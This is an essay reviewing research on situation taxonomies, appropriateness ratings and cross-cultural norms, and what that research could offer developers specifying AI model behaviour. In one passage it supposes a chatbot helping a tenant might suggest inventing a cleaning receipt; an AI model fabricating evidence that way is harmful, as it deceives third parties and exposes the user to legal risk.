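Bauditz and colleagues separated contact from construal differently, with one study in which contact hardly varied and another in which it varied freely. In the first, 186 students met weekly on Zoom for six weeks in same-sex groups of three or four, with fixed topics and a research assistant who followed a protocol. In the second, 1,596 people answered short surveys at random moments up to five times a day, producing 72,211 reports. They also recorded cues (who they were with, where they were and what they were doing).

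Both studies measured people's momentary personality, such as how hardworking or lazy, or how shy or sociable, they felt they were being. This is a self-description rather than a record of acts, so it is a less direct measure of behaviour than the 67 statements the Riverside students used.

The links between situation ratings and momentary personality were small. When someone rated a situation one standard deviation higher than usual on a DIAMONDS dimension, their personality in that moment differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average (0.095 in the laboratory and 0.089 in daily life). These averages include pairs of dimensions and personality measures that nobody expected to be linked. One of the stronger links, between Negativity and lower extraversion, reached a quarter of a standard deviation in the friendlier group sessions.

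These figures are consistent with the 0.66 correlation from Riverside, because that correlation compares whole profiles averaged over several situations, while each coefficient here relates one briefly measured dimension to one state at one moment. Many weak associations can together give a good prediction, but a rule that depends on a single dimension, such as "be more formal when Duty is high", would rely on only one of them.

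Since the overall pattern was much the same in the laboratory as in daily life, Bauditz and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends mainly on how people construe a situation. Context still mattered for some dimensions, and Duty fits the conclusion least well. People who saw more Duty in a situation were more conscientious during work but less conscientious during relaxation. They were also more extraverted at work and less extraverted when socialising. About a third of all the comparisons between contexts showed a reliable difference. The links between behaviour and Positivity or Negativity varied much less across contexts.

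This bears on the separation test, because if a Duty score of 5 goes with opposite behaviour at a desk and at a party, a rule about Duty also has to mention the desk or the party. A complete profile might distinguish the two, since the party would presumably score higher on pOsitivity and Sociality. Bauditz and colleagues examined each dimension's interaction with the cues separately, so whether a complete profile would be enough remains open. For now, a developer would be wise to let rules refer to both characteristics and cues.

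### How one person's answers inflate the links

In most of this research, the person who rates the situation also reports the behaviour, often within minutes. Somebody in a bad mood may rate a dinner as tense and recall being short with people, when a video would have shown that both the dinner and their manners were ordinary.

Suppose that mood accounts for a share c of the variation in people's ratings of situations, and for the same share of the variation in their reports of behaviour. If mood pushes both in the same direction and has nothing to do with the rest, then

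observed correlation = (1 − c) × true correlation + c

With a true correlation of 0.20 and c = 0.20, the observed correlation is 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. With no true correlation, it would still be 0.20. These numbers are illustrative, but the worry is realistic. Bauditz and colleagues note earlier work in which several links between perceived characteristics and momentary personality shrank or vanished once researchers accounted for people's current feelings.

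In the Riverside design, differences in how carefully students sorted would also be enough to produce a correlation between similarity and consistency. The fixed piles of a Q-sort stop students from agreeing with everything, but not from being careless. Two careless sorts barely correlate, whether they describe situations or behaviour, so a careless student would get low scores for both similarity and consistency, and a careful student would get higher scores for both. The researchers dropped one participant whom they suspected of answering at random, but others may have been careless to a lesser degree.

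The link can't be entirely an artefact, though. Carelessness by the students doesn't explain the 0.33, because the assistants sorted the situations. Kuper and colleagues also cite studies that found similar patterns when everyone responded to the same pictures or videos of situations, and others that found them using observers' reports of behaviour. The true strength of the Riverside link is probably between 0.33 and 0.66, because the thin descriptions on the cards lower the first figure and the shared rater raises the second.

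### Strong and weak situations

Some situations leave people little choice. Nearly everyone in a courtroom stands when the judge comes in, including people who hate being told what to do. On a free Sunday afternoon the same people do different things, and watching them could reveal a good deal about their personalities. Mischel, the critic of personality traits, called the first kind of situation strong and the second weak. He considered a situation strong to the degree that everyone understands it in the same way, expects the same response to be right, has a reason to respond that way and is able to.

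Sherman tested part of this idea on the Riverside data. Two raters used the RSQ to describe an ideal strong situation, giving the highest scores to statements about demands on the person, limits on behaviour and pressure to conform. Sherman then calculated how closely each student's situations resembled this ideal, and how closely the student's behaviour in each one matched their personality. A match would mean, for example, that someone who is generally more talkative than hostile is also more talkative than hostile at lunch. As the theory predicts, behaviour matched personality less well in stronger situations (standardised coefficient −0.26).

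The result is hard to attribute to strength itself. The more a student's situation resembled the strong ideal, the less it tended to resemble an ideal situation for feeling close to others (a correlation of −0.65), and behaviour matched personality best when students were with friends, family or partners. So students' behaviour may have matched their personality less because of rules and pressure, or just because their friends weren't there. Sherman also didn't test the other half of the theory, that people in strong situations behave alike.

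Still, the distinction between strong and weak situations would be useful in a behaviour specification. The specification can prescribe the expected response in a strong situation, but in a weak one there may be no single right answer, and it is better to instruct the AI to go by what the user seems to want. DIAMONDS has no dimension for strength. A court hearing and a tax return due at midnight could both be high in Duty, Intellect and Negativity, but only the hearing has rules about who may speak and when. The full RSQ does include statements about such limits, so this information was available before the researchers reduced the list to eight dimensions.

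### From what people do to what a model should do

Even a perfect prediction of behaviour would only give a descriptive norm, meaning what people typically do rather than what they should do. That is enough for an agent that schedules someone's appointments, which needs to predict what its user will do and can use the links between dimensions and behaviour as they stand. A developer deciding how a model should behave can't, partly because the diaries record the behaviour of the person in the situation, and the assistant is usually not that person. For example, a person whose situation is high in Negativity tends to criticise themselves, but the assistant they are talking to should criticise neither them nor itself.

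The problem is worse for Adversity and Deception. *Examining Differences Between Situations of Sociality and Aversiveness on Behavioral Outcomes* (Sanchez, 2023) compared adverse and social situations in reports from 21 countries. In adverse situations, people behaved more negatively and their behaviour varied more from one person to the next. An AI copying human behaviour in those situations would therefore have a less consistent pattern to follow, and that pattern would set a poor example.

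Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that her landlord has invented damage to keep her deposit, and asks for help with a reply. The situation is high in Adversity and Deception. If the model did what people tend to do when they see deception around them, it might suggest inventing something in return, such as a cleaning receipt. A good assistant would help her write a firm letter, ask what photographs she has and keep to the facts. The two dimensions still help identify a conversation in which the model needs to be careful about honesty, but the rule about honesty has to come from somewhere else, and appropriateness ratings are a more promising source.

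The diaries also contain few situations like the tenant's. When Sherman grouped the Riverside situations into classes, about 36 per cent were social and only 3 per cent were unpleasant. In *Renovating Situation Taxonomies*, Morse, Neel and colleagues (2015) analysed the same students' reports and found that situations calling for self-protection were among the less common. Adversity and Deception also had the lowest average ratings in both 2026 studies. This may accurately reflect a student's week, but people often turn to an assistant because something has gone wrong. A developer who relied on the diaries would therefore have the least evidence about the conversations in which a mistake could do the most harm.

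## Rating studies: whether situations predict what is judged appropriate

Diaries record what people did, including things they would not defend. To learn what people consider appropriate, researchers usually ask participants to fill in a grid with behaviours down the side and situations along the top. In each cell, participants rate the appropriateness of a situated behaviour, which is one behaviour paired with one situation, such as laughing in church.

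Price and Bouffard (1974) pioneered the grid of behaviours and situations in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*. They asked students to keep a detailed diary for a day and picked out 15 everyday acts, including talking, eating, belching, crying and fighting. They paired these with 15 situations, ranging from a church service and a job interview to a bar and one's own room. Then 52 undergraduates rated all 225 pairs from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

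Some behaviours received higher average ratings than others, as eating did over shouting. Some situations also received higher average ratings across all the behaviours. Behaviours and situations also interacted, meaning that a particular behaviour suited a particular situation better or worse than the two averages would suggest. Behaviours, situations and their interaction each explained a substantial share of the variation. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports that the raters differed less. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules, because there would be little to write down if every rater had a private standard.

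### Why the interaction matters

A small invented grid shows why a developer should care about the interaction.

| | Party | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Crying | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average of 5.5: 2.5² + 1.5² + 3.5² + 2.5² = 27. One behaviour averages half a point above 5.5 and the other half a point below, so differences between the behaviours account for 4 × 0.5² = 1 of the 27. Differences between the two situations account for another 1 by the same calculation, and the remaining 25 is interaction.

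Someone who knew only that the situation was a funeral would have to guess a rating of 6 for every behaviour, which is two points too high for talking and two points too low for crying. Someone who knew only the behaviour would do no better. *Cultures and Persons*, a paper on norms in cross-cultural psychology, makes the general point that a norm has to specify both the behaviour and the kind of situation.

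Real grids are less extreme. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the 1974 exercise with 555 Americans, using the same 15 situations and a longer list of 37 behaviours. To test whether a behaviour's average rating depends on which situations are in the grid, they randomly split the situations into groups of seven and eight and correlated the behaviours' average ratings in the two groups. Four such splits gave correlations between 0.83 and 0.92.

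Those correlations allow a rough estimate of the interaction. If V_B is the variance between behaviours and V_I is the variance due to interaction, then

correlation ≈ V_B / (V_B + V_I / 7.5)

because averaging over seven or eight situations shrinks the interaction by about that factor. Solving for V_I gives a value between 0.65 and 1.5 times V_B. Some of this is rating error, but probably not much, since more than 30 people rated each pair. So the interaction is about as large as the differences between behaviours, and a rulebook that classed behaviours as good or bad without regard to context would miss roughly half of what distinguishes them in any one situation. Eriksson and colleagues remark that context affects different behaviours in a fairly constant way, but that is hard to square with their own correlations or with the interaction in the 1974 data.

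### How much a situation permits

Price and Bouffard used the term "situational constraint" for how few behaviours people judge appropriate in a situation. Researchers measure it by averaging the appropriateness ratings of all the behaviours in that situation, and a low average means high constraint. The idea is close to Mischel's distinction between strong and weak situations, but it concerns what people approve of rather than what they do.

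Later research supports the measure. *The culture of the situation* (Gelfand and Lun, 2013) describes a later grid of 12 behaviours and 15 situations, in which job interviews, funerals and libraries were among the most constrained situations, and bedrooms, public parks and parties were among the least. The researchers also asked people directly whether each situation has clear rules and makes them watch what they do, and the answers closely matched the scores from the grid. Eight of the situations had also been in the 1974 study, and Americans' scores more than 30 years later put them in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

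A developer could use constraint to decide how cautious a model should be by default. A model helping someone at a funeral should probably take fewer liberties than one helping at a party. But the score does not show which few behaviours are acceptable, and it depends on which behaviours are listed. In the invented grid, the funeral comes out as less constrained than the party (an average of 6 against 5), which is clearly wrong, because crying makes up half the list. A list of whispering, standing still and wearing black would have the same effect. Longer lists reduce the problem, and the match with people's direct answers suggests that it did not distort the results of the real studies much.

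Constraint also seems to affect how much people agree. In *The Search for Predictable Settings* (1985), participants predicted what they would do in various settings. They agreed more when settings were highly constrained, and also when settings were prototypical, meaning typical of their class. This supports Mischel's claim that people behave alike in strong situations, the half of his theory that Sherman did not test with the Riverside diaries. However, people's predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than observations of it.

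The result about prototypes suggests that precise rules are safest in typical situations. Most people know how to behave at an ordinary job interview, but they may disagree about how to behave at one held on a hiking trail.

### Sorting situations by what suits them

Constraint ranks situations from permissive to strict, which leaves out most of the interaction between situations and behaviours. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, used a grid of the two to sort situations into kinds. He correlated each pair of situations across all the behaviours, so two situations counted as similar if the same behaviours were appropriate in both. The situations fell into four clusters. The behaviours, correlated across situations, also fell into four, and some clusters of behaviours were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations.

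If studies with more situations found similar clusters, a specification could state one rule for each combination of clusters. A four-by-four table would need 16 rules, instead of one for every cell of a large grid. But correlations ignore the overall level of ratings. Suppose people rate talking, laughing and shouting at 8, 6 and 4 in one place and at 5, 3 and 1 in another. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, yet shouting is tolerable in the first place and close to forbidden in the second. A specification built on clusters like Price's would therefore also need a measure of constraint.

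Unlike situation classes based on shared cues or similar profiles, these clusters come from the norms themselves, so they are a useful check on a taxonomy. Researchers could score Price's situations on DIAMONDS and see whether situations in the same cluster have similar profiles. If two situations had nearly the same profile but belonged to different clusters, DIAMONDS would have failed the separation test for that pair.

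### Behaviours that are acceptable almost anywhere

Appropriateness also depends on the behaviour, and a few simple qualities explain much of this. Eriksson and colleagues proposed that people disapprove of behaviours that impose on bystanders and are more lenient towards those that are enjoyable to do. Their participants rated each behaviour from 1 to 5 on how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable it is. The researchers then compared these ratings with the behaviour's average appropriateness across the 15 situations. The table shows six of the 37 behaviours.

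| Behaviour | Appropriateness (0–9) | Pleasure | Aggression | Space taken | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.71 | 1.39 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 4.55 |
| Do a jigsaw puzzle | 3.00 | 3.85 | 1.35 | 3.99 | 1.34 |
| Cry | 4.05 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 3.70 |
| Read | 5.28 | 4.32 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| Laugh | 6.82 | 4.66 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 4.25 |
| Drink water | 7.70 | 4.19 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.66 |

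Across all 37 behaviours, appropriateness correlated at −0.71 with aggressiveness, −0.47 with taking up space, −0.36 with loudness and 0.70 with pleasure. A single index combining the four explained 62 per cent of the differences between behaviours. Men and women gave the behaviours almost identical average ratings, as did liberals and conservatives, and people with and without a college degree. Some norms have other sources. The researchers give the example of sex in public, which is pleasurable and probably no noisier than many permitted activities, but there are very strong norms against it.

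The 62 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of context, because the researchers averaged over situations before they calculated it. The qualities may still help to explain the interaction. Loudness bothers bystanders who want quiet, but few people at a football game do. Shouting can even help somebody if it warns them of a falling branch. A rule such as "don't disturb people who are trying to concentrate" combines a quality of the behaviour with a quality of the situation, and it covers behaviours that nobody listed. A text-based assistant can't be loud, but its replies can be long, blunt or flippant, and each of these is a burden in some situations and welcome in others.

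Norms also change. Comparable ratings from 1974 exist for only 14 of the behaviours, and most of these had become somewhat less acceptable by 2023, especially fighting and arguing. Ratings tended to drop more for behaviours that imposed more on others, but how pleasurable a behaviour was made no difference. The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on 14 behaviours and compares students in 1974 with a broader sample in 2023. However, a survey of 90 societies by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, also found that norms had tightened against the most inconsiderate behaviours while loosening overall. A developer who relied on appropriateness ratings would have to collect new ones from time to time.

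### The equation a taxonomy would need

None of these grids uses a taxonomy of situation characteristics. For DIAMONDS to predict appropriateness, one would have to calculate a rating for each behaviour from the situation's profile. The simplest way is a linear regression:

A(b, s) = a_b + w_b1·p₁(s) + w_b2·p₂(s) + … + w_b8·p₈(s) + e

Here A(b, s) is the appropriateness of behaviour b in situation s, and p₁(s) to p₈(s) are the situation's scores on the eight dimensions. The intercept a_b is the rating the behaviour would receive if all eight scores were zero. Each weight w is how much the behaviour's rating changes when a dimension goes up by one point, and e is the part of the rating that the profile does not predict.

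The weights have to differ between behaviours. If they were all the same, a change of situation would raise or lower every behaviour by the same amount, and the equation could capture constraint but none of the interaction. In the invented grid, suppose the party scores 1 on pOsitivity and the funeral scores 0, and ignore the other dimensions. Then

talking = 4 + 4 × pOsitivity

crying = 8 − 6 × pOsitivity

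These two lines reproduce all four ratings exactly, but with only two situations, any difference between them, such as the number of balloons, would work equally well.

A larger grid has the same problem in a less obvious form. The full equation has nine parameters for each behaviour (an intercept and eight weights), so with nine situations it can normally fit any set of ratings perfectly. With more situations it can still fit chance patterns. If the eight dimensions were replaced with random numbers, a regression across n situations would still explain, on average, 8/(n − 1) of the variance in the ratings.

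| Situations in the grid | Variance that eight random dimensions would explain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89 per cent |
| 15 | 57 per cent |
| 81 | 10 per cent |

So a study with 15 situations could report that DIAMONDS explains more than half of the variation in how appropriate laughter is, and this would be no evidence that DIAMONDS predicts appropriateness. Recruiting thousands more raters would not help, because there would still be only 15 situations. Real dimensions also tend to correlate with one another (demanding work often involves hard thinking, for example), which makes it harder to estimate the weight of each one.

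A grid of 81 situations and 37 behaviours has 2,997 cells, between five and six times as many as Eriksson and colleagues used. A survey that large is feasible, and it might be cheaper if language models could estimate some of the ratings accurately. Researchers could also reduce the number of parameters in the equation, which has 333 if each of the 37 behaviours has its own intercept and eight weights. If each of these nine quantities instead depended on how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable a behaviour is, each would need only an intercept and four weights, for a total of 45 parameters. Researchers could then use the equation to predict ratings for behaviours that nobody had rated in any situation. They would still need ratings from many situations, because this method pools information only across behaviours.

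### The closest test so far

No published study seems to have regressed appropriateness ratings on all eight DIAMONDS dimensions, or on the whole of a rival taxonomy. This is the main missing test, because a developer who wants to write rules in terms of situation profiles needs to know whether those profiles predict what people judge appropriate. The term "appropriateness" can mislead anyone searching for such a study, because Sanchez relates DIAMONDS to "behavioral appropriateness" but defines it as how widely a behaviour occurs across situations, which is a descriptive norm.

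The nearest attempt, *Vocal display rules in everyday life* (Kamiloğlu, 2026), examined the sounds people make. For a week, 142 adults, mostly young women at university, received three short surveys a day. Participants reported where they were and who was with them, rated the situation on seven characteristics, and ticked any of ten sounds they had recently heard or made there, such as laughs, sighs, gasps and screams. For each sound, they estimated how appropriate most people would find it in that situation. This produced 3,821 ratings.

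Three of the seven characteristics came from DIAMONDS: positivity, negativity and sociality. The others were formality, power (whether those present clearly differed in power), briskness (how lively the situation was) and novelty. Together the seven explained 7.2 per cent of the variance in appropriateness. Location explained 2.7 per cent and company 1.7 per cent, while the type of sound explained 16.1 per cent.

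This is modest support for characteristics over cues. The comparison favours the model with characteristics, because it had more predictors. That model also included each participant's average on every characteristic, so part of the 7.2 per cent may reflect differences between people rather than between situations. These figures can't be compared with the 62 per cent for everyday behaviours, which concerns averages over many raters and situations. Averaging removes most of the noise in one person's rating at one moment.

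When all seven characteristics were in one model, formality (−0.19) and power (−0.18) had the largest weights, and both made sounds less acceptable. Sociality (0.17) and positivity (0.15) made sounds more acceptable, and negativity had no reliable effect. Neither formality nor power is a DIAMONDS dimension. Power was already one of the more serious gaps in DIAMONDS, and formality now looks like another. An assistant that drafts messages would almost certainly need to take both into account.

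The weights also differed from one sound to another, as the equation requires. More sociable situations made laughter more acceptable (0.39) and grunting less so (−0.36). Briskness made laughing and screaming more acceptable, but it had almost no effect on average (0.02), so a researcher who gave every sound the same weights would have concluded that it doesn't matter.

Descriptive and injunctive norms can diverge widely, as the data on sighing show. Participants reported sighs most often at work or school, in 47 per cent of surveys there, but rated them as more appropriate at home. A model that used frequency alone to predict appropriateness would therefore rank these settings in the wrong order.

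Kamiloğlu's design probably understates how much situations matter. Participants rated only sounds that had occurred, so the data contain few pairings of situation and sound that everyone would condemn, such as screaming in a library. A grid includes those pairings because participants rate every combination. But in Kamiloğlu's study the same person rated both the situation and the sound, which can inflate the links between them, as in diary studies.

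A proper test would avoid both problems. One group of people would score 80 or more situations on the full taxonomy, and another group would rate how appropriate each behaviour is in them. Researchers would estimate the weights from some of the situations and then predict the ratings in the rest, since a good fit to the situations used for the estimate proves little. They should also compare the predictions with those from a plain list of cues, such as the place, the people present and their roles. They would also have to replace behaviours such as belching with ones relevant to an AI assistant, since developers need to know when people think it appropriate for one to joke, volunteer criticism, ask a personal question or decline to help.

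## Cross-national surveys: how norms differ between societies

Much of the evidence on appropriateness so far comes from Americans, but people use AI models almost everywhere, and a rule that suits a library in Ohio may not suit one in Athens. Researchers have used the grid of behaviours and situations in dozens of countries to see how far its ratings hold across societies. One of the two largest surveys ranked nations from strict to permissive, and the other found that people around the world largely agree about what is appropriate where. Despite seeming to conflict, these findings can both be right because the surveys measured different things.

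### Tight and loose societies

Societies range from tight, with many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, to loose, with weaker norms and more tolerance. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) measured this in 33 nations by surveying 6,823 people, about half of them students, between 2000 and 2003. Participants rated six statements about their country, for example that people there almost always comply with social norms. Pakistan (12.3) and Malaysia (11.8) had the highest tightness scores, and Ukraine (1.6) and Estonia (2.6) had the lowest. The United States scored 5.1, a little below the average of 6.5.

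The same people also rated the grid of 12 behaviours and 15 situations that Gelfand and Lun later described. Everyday situations were more constrained in nations whose inhabitants reported greater tightness. The correlation was 0.55, so reported tightness accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation between nations in how constrained these situations are.

Tighter nations also tended to have had more natural disasters (0.47) and more territorial threats from neighbours (0.41), even after Gelfand allowed for national wealth. The theory is that people who face such threats need strong norms to coordinate, though the correlations can't establish what causes what. For a developer, the origins of tightness matter less than whether a tightness score could adapt a model to a country. The simplest way to use one would be

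A(b, s, c) = A(b, s) + t_c

Here A(b, s) is the worldwide average rating of behaviour b in situation s, and t_c is a single number for country c, negative if the country is tight. Under this equation, moving from one country to another changes the acceptability of every behaviour in every situation by the same amount.

### Estonia and Greece

*The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness* (Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand, 2015) looks closely at two of the 33 nations. In the study, 200 Estonians and 276 Greeks rated 15 behaviours in 15 situations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The Greeks were stricter, with an average rating of 3.22 against the Estonians' 3.66. If the equation were right, the gap would be about 0.44 in every situation. The table shows eight of the fifteen situations.

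| Situation | Estonia | Greece | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3.42 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| Workplace | 3.75 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Classroom | 3.37 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Funeral | 2.63 | 2.05 | 0.58 |
| Job interview | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Bedroom | 5.54 | 5.23 | 0.31 |
| Doctor's office | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| City pavement | 4.12 | 4.07 | 0.05 |

The gap between Estonians and Greeks is about twice the average in classrooms and workplaces and almost zero on the pavement. Realo and colleagues had expected larger gaps at school and work because Greece scores higher on power distance, the extent to which a culture emphasises differences between superiors and subordinates. The ratings of arguing support this explanation. In both settings, the two groups differed most on arguing, which the Estonians found far more acceptable.

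Power distance can't be the whole explanation. Doctors have authority over patients, but there was hardly any gap in the doctor's office, and the largest gap was in the library, where nobody is obviously in charge. Still, a model that adapts to different countries would need some way to represent power, which DIAMONDS lacks. A Greek student who wants to dispute a mark might need a more deferential email than an Estonian student would, but that doesn't mean the model should be more formal with Greek users about everything.

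At funerals, the two groups differed most about singing, which Estonians considered highly appropriate and Greeks considered one of the least appropriate things to do. Realo and colleagues attribute this to custom, since Estonians still sing at the graveside, while the Greek tradition of singing laments has gradually faded. An Estonian and a Greek funeral could have the same situation profile, so a specification that relied only on profiles would get the norm for singing wrong at one of them.

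The researchers also checked the ratings against what people do. Pairs of psychology students counted behaviours in eight public places in Tallinn and Athens, for 20 minutes at a time. In the six places that the questionnaire also covered, behaviours rated as more appropriate were generally more frequent. The correlations ranged from 0.38 in an Estonian park to 0.86 at a Greek funeral. However, behaviour differed reliably between the two cities in only two of the eight places, the pavement and the funeral, although the questionnaires had shown differences almost everywhere. Norms may differ more than behaviour does, but the researchers could easily have missed real differences because they had only two sessions in most places and a single Greek funeral.

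### Ninety societies

Despite these gaps, Estonians and Greeks ranked the 15 situations in nearly the same order, from the job interview to the bedroom (rank correlation 0.90). The Greek averages span 3.38 points, more than three times the largest gap between the two countries.

The 2025 survey by Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with 25,422 participants in 90 societies. It covered 15 behaviours in 10 situations. All the situations and 12 of the behaviours came from Gelfand's grid, and the researchers added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. To prevent fatigue, each participant rated only a random selection of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, but each combination still received about 54 ratings per society. The main results come from the 71 societies in the researchers' pre-specified sample, but the patterns across societies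 were much the same in the full data and among participants who passed an attention check.

Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people worldwide consider inappropriate at a funeral and fine on the street. A model would therefore predict whether a behaviour is appropriate more accurately from the situation than from the country.

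The same set of ratings could easily produce both this result and the one in Gelfand's survey, in which nationality accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in constraint. Gelfand's figure compares people's average ratings across the whole grid. Averaging removes differences between situations, such as the difference between laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral, so the 31 per cent applies only to variation in how strict each person is in general.

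The choice of items probably exaggerates how much nations agree. Gelfand's team started with 34 behaviours and 35 situations, held focus groups in each nation, and kept only items that were relevant, unambiguous and translatable everywhere. This was a sensible way to make ratings comparable, but it excluded customs that exist only in some places, which are the ones a visitor or a model is most likely to get wrong.

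### Why people disapprove

To explain the ratings, Eriksson and colleagues also asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a situated behaviour. Participants could answer that the behaviour is vulgar, is inconsiderate, lacks sense or has some other problem, or that no one would disapprove of it. The score for each concern is the proportion of people who chose it.

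The analysis divides each worldwide rating into three parts:

rating = overall average + behaviour part + setting part

The behaviour part is how far a behaviour's average rating across all situations lies above or below the overall average. In the invented grid of parties and funerals, crying averaged 5 and the overall average was 5.5, so the behaviour part is −0.5. The setting part is how far the behaviour's rating in one situation lies above or below its own average. Crying at a funeral scored 8, so the setting part is +3. The setting part includes situational constraint and the interaction between behaviours and situations, which together are most of what a context-dependent specification has to get right.

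Eriksson and colleagues found that concerns about vulgarity and inconsiderateness together explained 72 per cent of the differences between behaviours. Concerns that a behaviour is inconsiderate or senseless in a particular setting explained 89 per cent of the differences between settings. The next table shows how much each concern depends on the situation. Its last column shows how closely more and less individualistic societies agreed about which behaviours raise that concern in which situations.

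| Concern | Example | Variation that depends on the situation | Correlation between the two groups of societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 9 per cent | 0.96 |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 60 per cent | 0.92 |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 79 per cent | 0.88 |

Judging by these percentages, a developer could probably write one rule about vulgarity for nearly all situations, while rules about the other two concerns would have to refer to the setting. But all ten situations were public or semi-public. The survey left out the bedroom, which was in Gelfand's grid, and few people would call kissing there vulgar. The 9 per cent would probably have been higher if the survey had included more private situations. Privacy probably also affects whether people find a chatbot vulgar, since many people swear when they talk to one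 alone and might not mind if it swore too.

The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the concern scores come close to restating disapproval. Let V, I and N be the proportions of people who chose vulgar, inconsiderate and lacking sense, O the proportion who chose another problem, and Z the proportion who thought that no one would disapprove. Since everybody chose one option,

V + I + N + O + Z = 1

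If a behaviour moves to a different setting, the changes in the five proportions must add up to zero. Vulgarity barely changes with the setting, so if few people chose "other", the change in I + N is roughly the change in Z with its sign reversed. The predictor is therefore close to the proportion of people who think that someone would disapprove, and we would expect that to track how inappropriate the behaviour is. The 72 per cent figure has the same weakness. Lack of sense depends mostly on the setting, so behaviours differ little in it on average, and V + I again mostly measures whether people think someone would disapprove.

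So neither figure shows that the kind of concern matters. Better evidence would be a difference in how societies treat vulgarity and inconsiderateness, for instance if some were lenient about one and strict about the other.

### Individualistic morality

Eriksson and colleagues measured how much priority people in different societies give to protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity, which they call individualistic morality. Participants answered nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

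More individualistic societies were more permissive overall, and individualistic morality accounted for 57 per cent of the differences between societies. Each extra point on individualistic morality went with ratings about 0.28 higher on the six-point scale. Ethiopia and Sweden are 3.2 points apart, so the model implies a gap of roughly 0.9 in their ratings. The link held when the researchers controlled for national income and for similarities between neighbouring societies and between those with related languages.

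More individualistic societies were especially lenient about vulgar behaviours but relatively strict about inconsiderate ones. This is the survey's best evidence that concerns such as vulgarity and inconsiderateness are distinct, because they could not have opposite effects if each merely restated disapproval. These effects are small, however, with standardised coefficients of 0.02 for vulgarity and about −0.05 for inconsiderateness, compared with 0.13 for overall permissiveness.

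According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, written by members of the team, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema have looser norms about laughing in the park. A model that relied on a single tightness score for each country would therefore also get one of these norms wrong.

The same approach seems to work for morally contentious behaviours. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predicted norms about 19 such behaviours in 42 societies from how much concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type. These factors explained 76 per cent of the variance in the norms.

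A behaviour's lack of sense largely reflected how unusual it was. More individualistic societies judged senseless behaviours more harshly, but this effect almost disappeared once the 2025 analysis accounted for perceived commonness. Across the 150 situated behaviours, perceived commonness and appropriateness correlated at 0.84. Descriptive and injunctive norms therefore seem to match closely for mundane public behaviour, unlike in Kamiloğlu's data on sighing. But participants only estimated commonness, and some may have assumed that acceptable behaviours were common.

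A developer who wanted to weight the three concerns for a particular society could ask people there how much each one matters to them. That would work well for inconsiderateness, whose stated importance in a society correlated at 0.84 with its actual effect on ratings. It would work badly for vulgarity (0.37) and lack of sense (0.25), so it would be better to estimate those weights from the ratings.

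### What changed in twenty years

Eriksson and colleagues' survey overlapped with Gelfand's grid, so they could compare ratings from 2000–2003 with ratings from 2023–2024 for 12 behaviours in 10 situations. Most norms had changed little, but the small changes were consistent across the 22 societies in the main comparison.

| Behaviour | Average change (six-point scale) | Societies where ratings rose |
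|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100 per cent |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95 per cent |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86 per cent |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59 per cent |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41 per cent |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14 per cent |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18 per cent |

The researchers had expected norms to shift towards a more individualistic morality. The stricter view of inconsiderate behaviour fits that prediction, but vulgar behaviour also became less acceptable, when they had expected it to become more acceptable. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm. This explanation is plausible for flirting but less so for cursing, which they also give as an example, because ratings of cursing rose slightly.

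Some of the change may come from differences in method. Gelfand's collaborators recruited many adults in public places and evening classes, and every participant rated the full grid. The later survey was almost entirely online, and each person rated only part of the grid. These differences could easily shift all the ratings a little, but they don't as easily explain why crying was rated more acceptable in all 22 societies and arguing less acceptable in most.

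### Who and what the survey missed

At least 55 per cent of the participants in the 2025 survey were students, and the average age was 27. The researchers compared their samples with representative surveys and found that societies' scores matched fairly well on religious belief (a correlation of 0.81) and on attitudes to issues such as divorce and abortion (0.72). This suggests that the samples reflect their societies' values, but it doesn't establish that students and older people agree about everyday behaviour, such as using a phone in a restaurant.

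The choice of situations may matter more. The survey dropped five of Gelfand's fifteen situations, including the classroom, where Estonians and Greeks were nearly a point apart. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about authority or loyalty would probably matter in hierarchical settings or between rival groups, which they did not study. Much of what people ask an assistant to do involves bosses, teachers, parents or officials, so agreement about how to behave in parks and on buses is weak evidence that people would agree on how to word a complaint to a manager.

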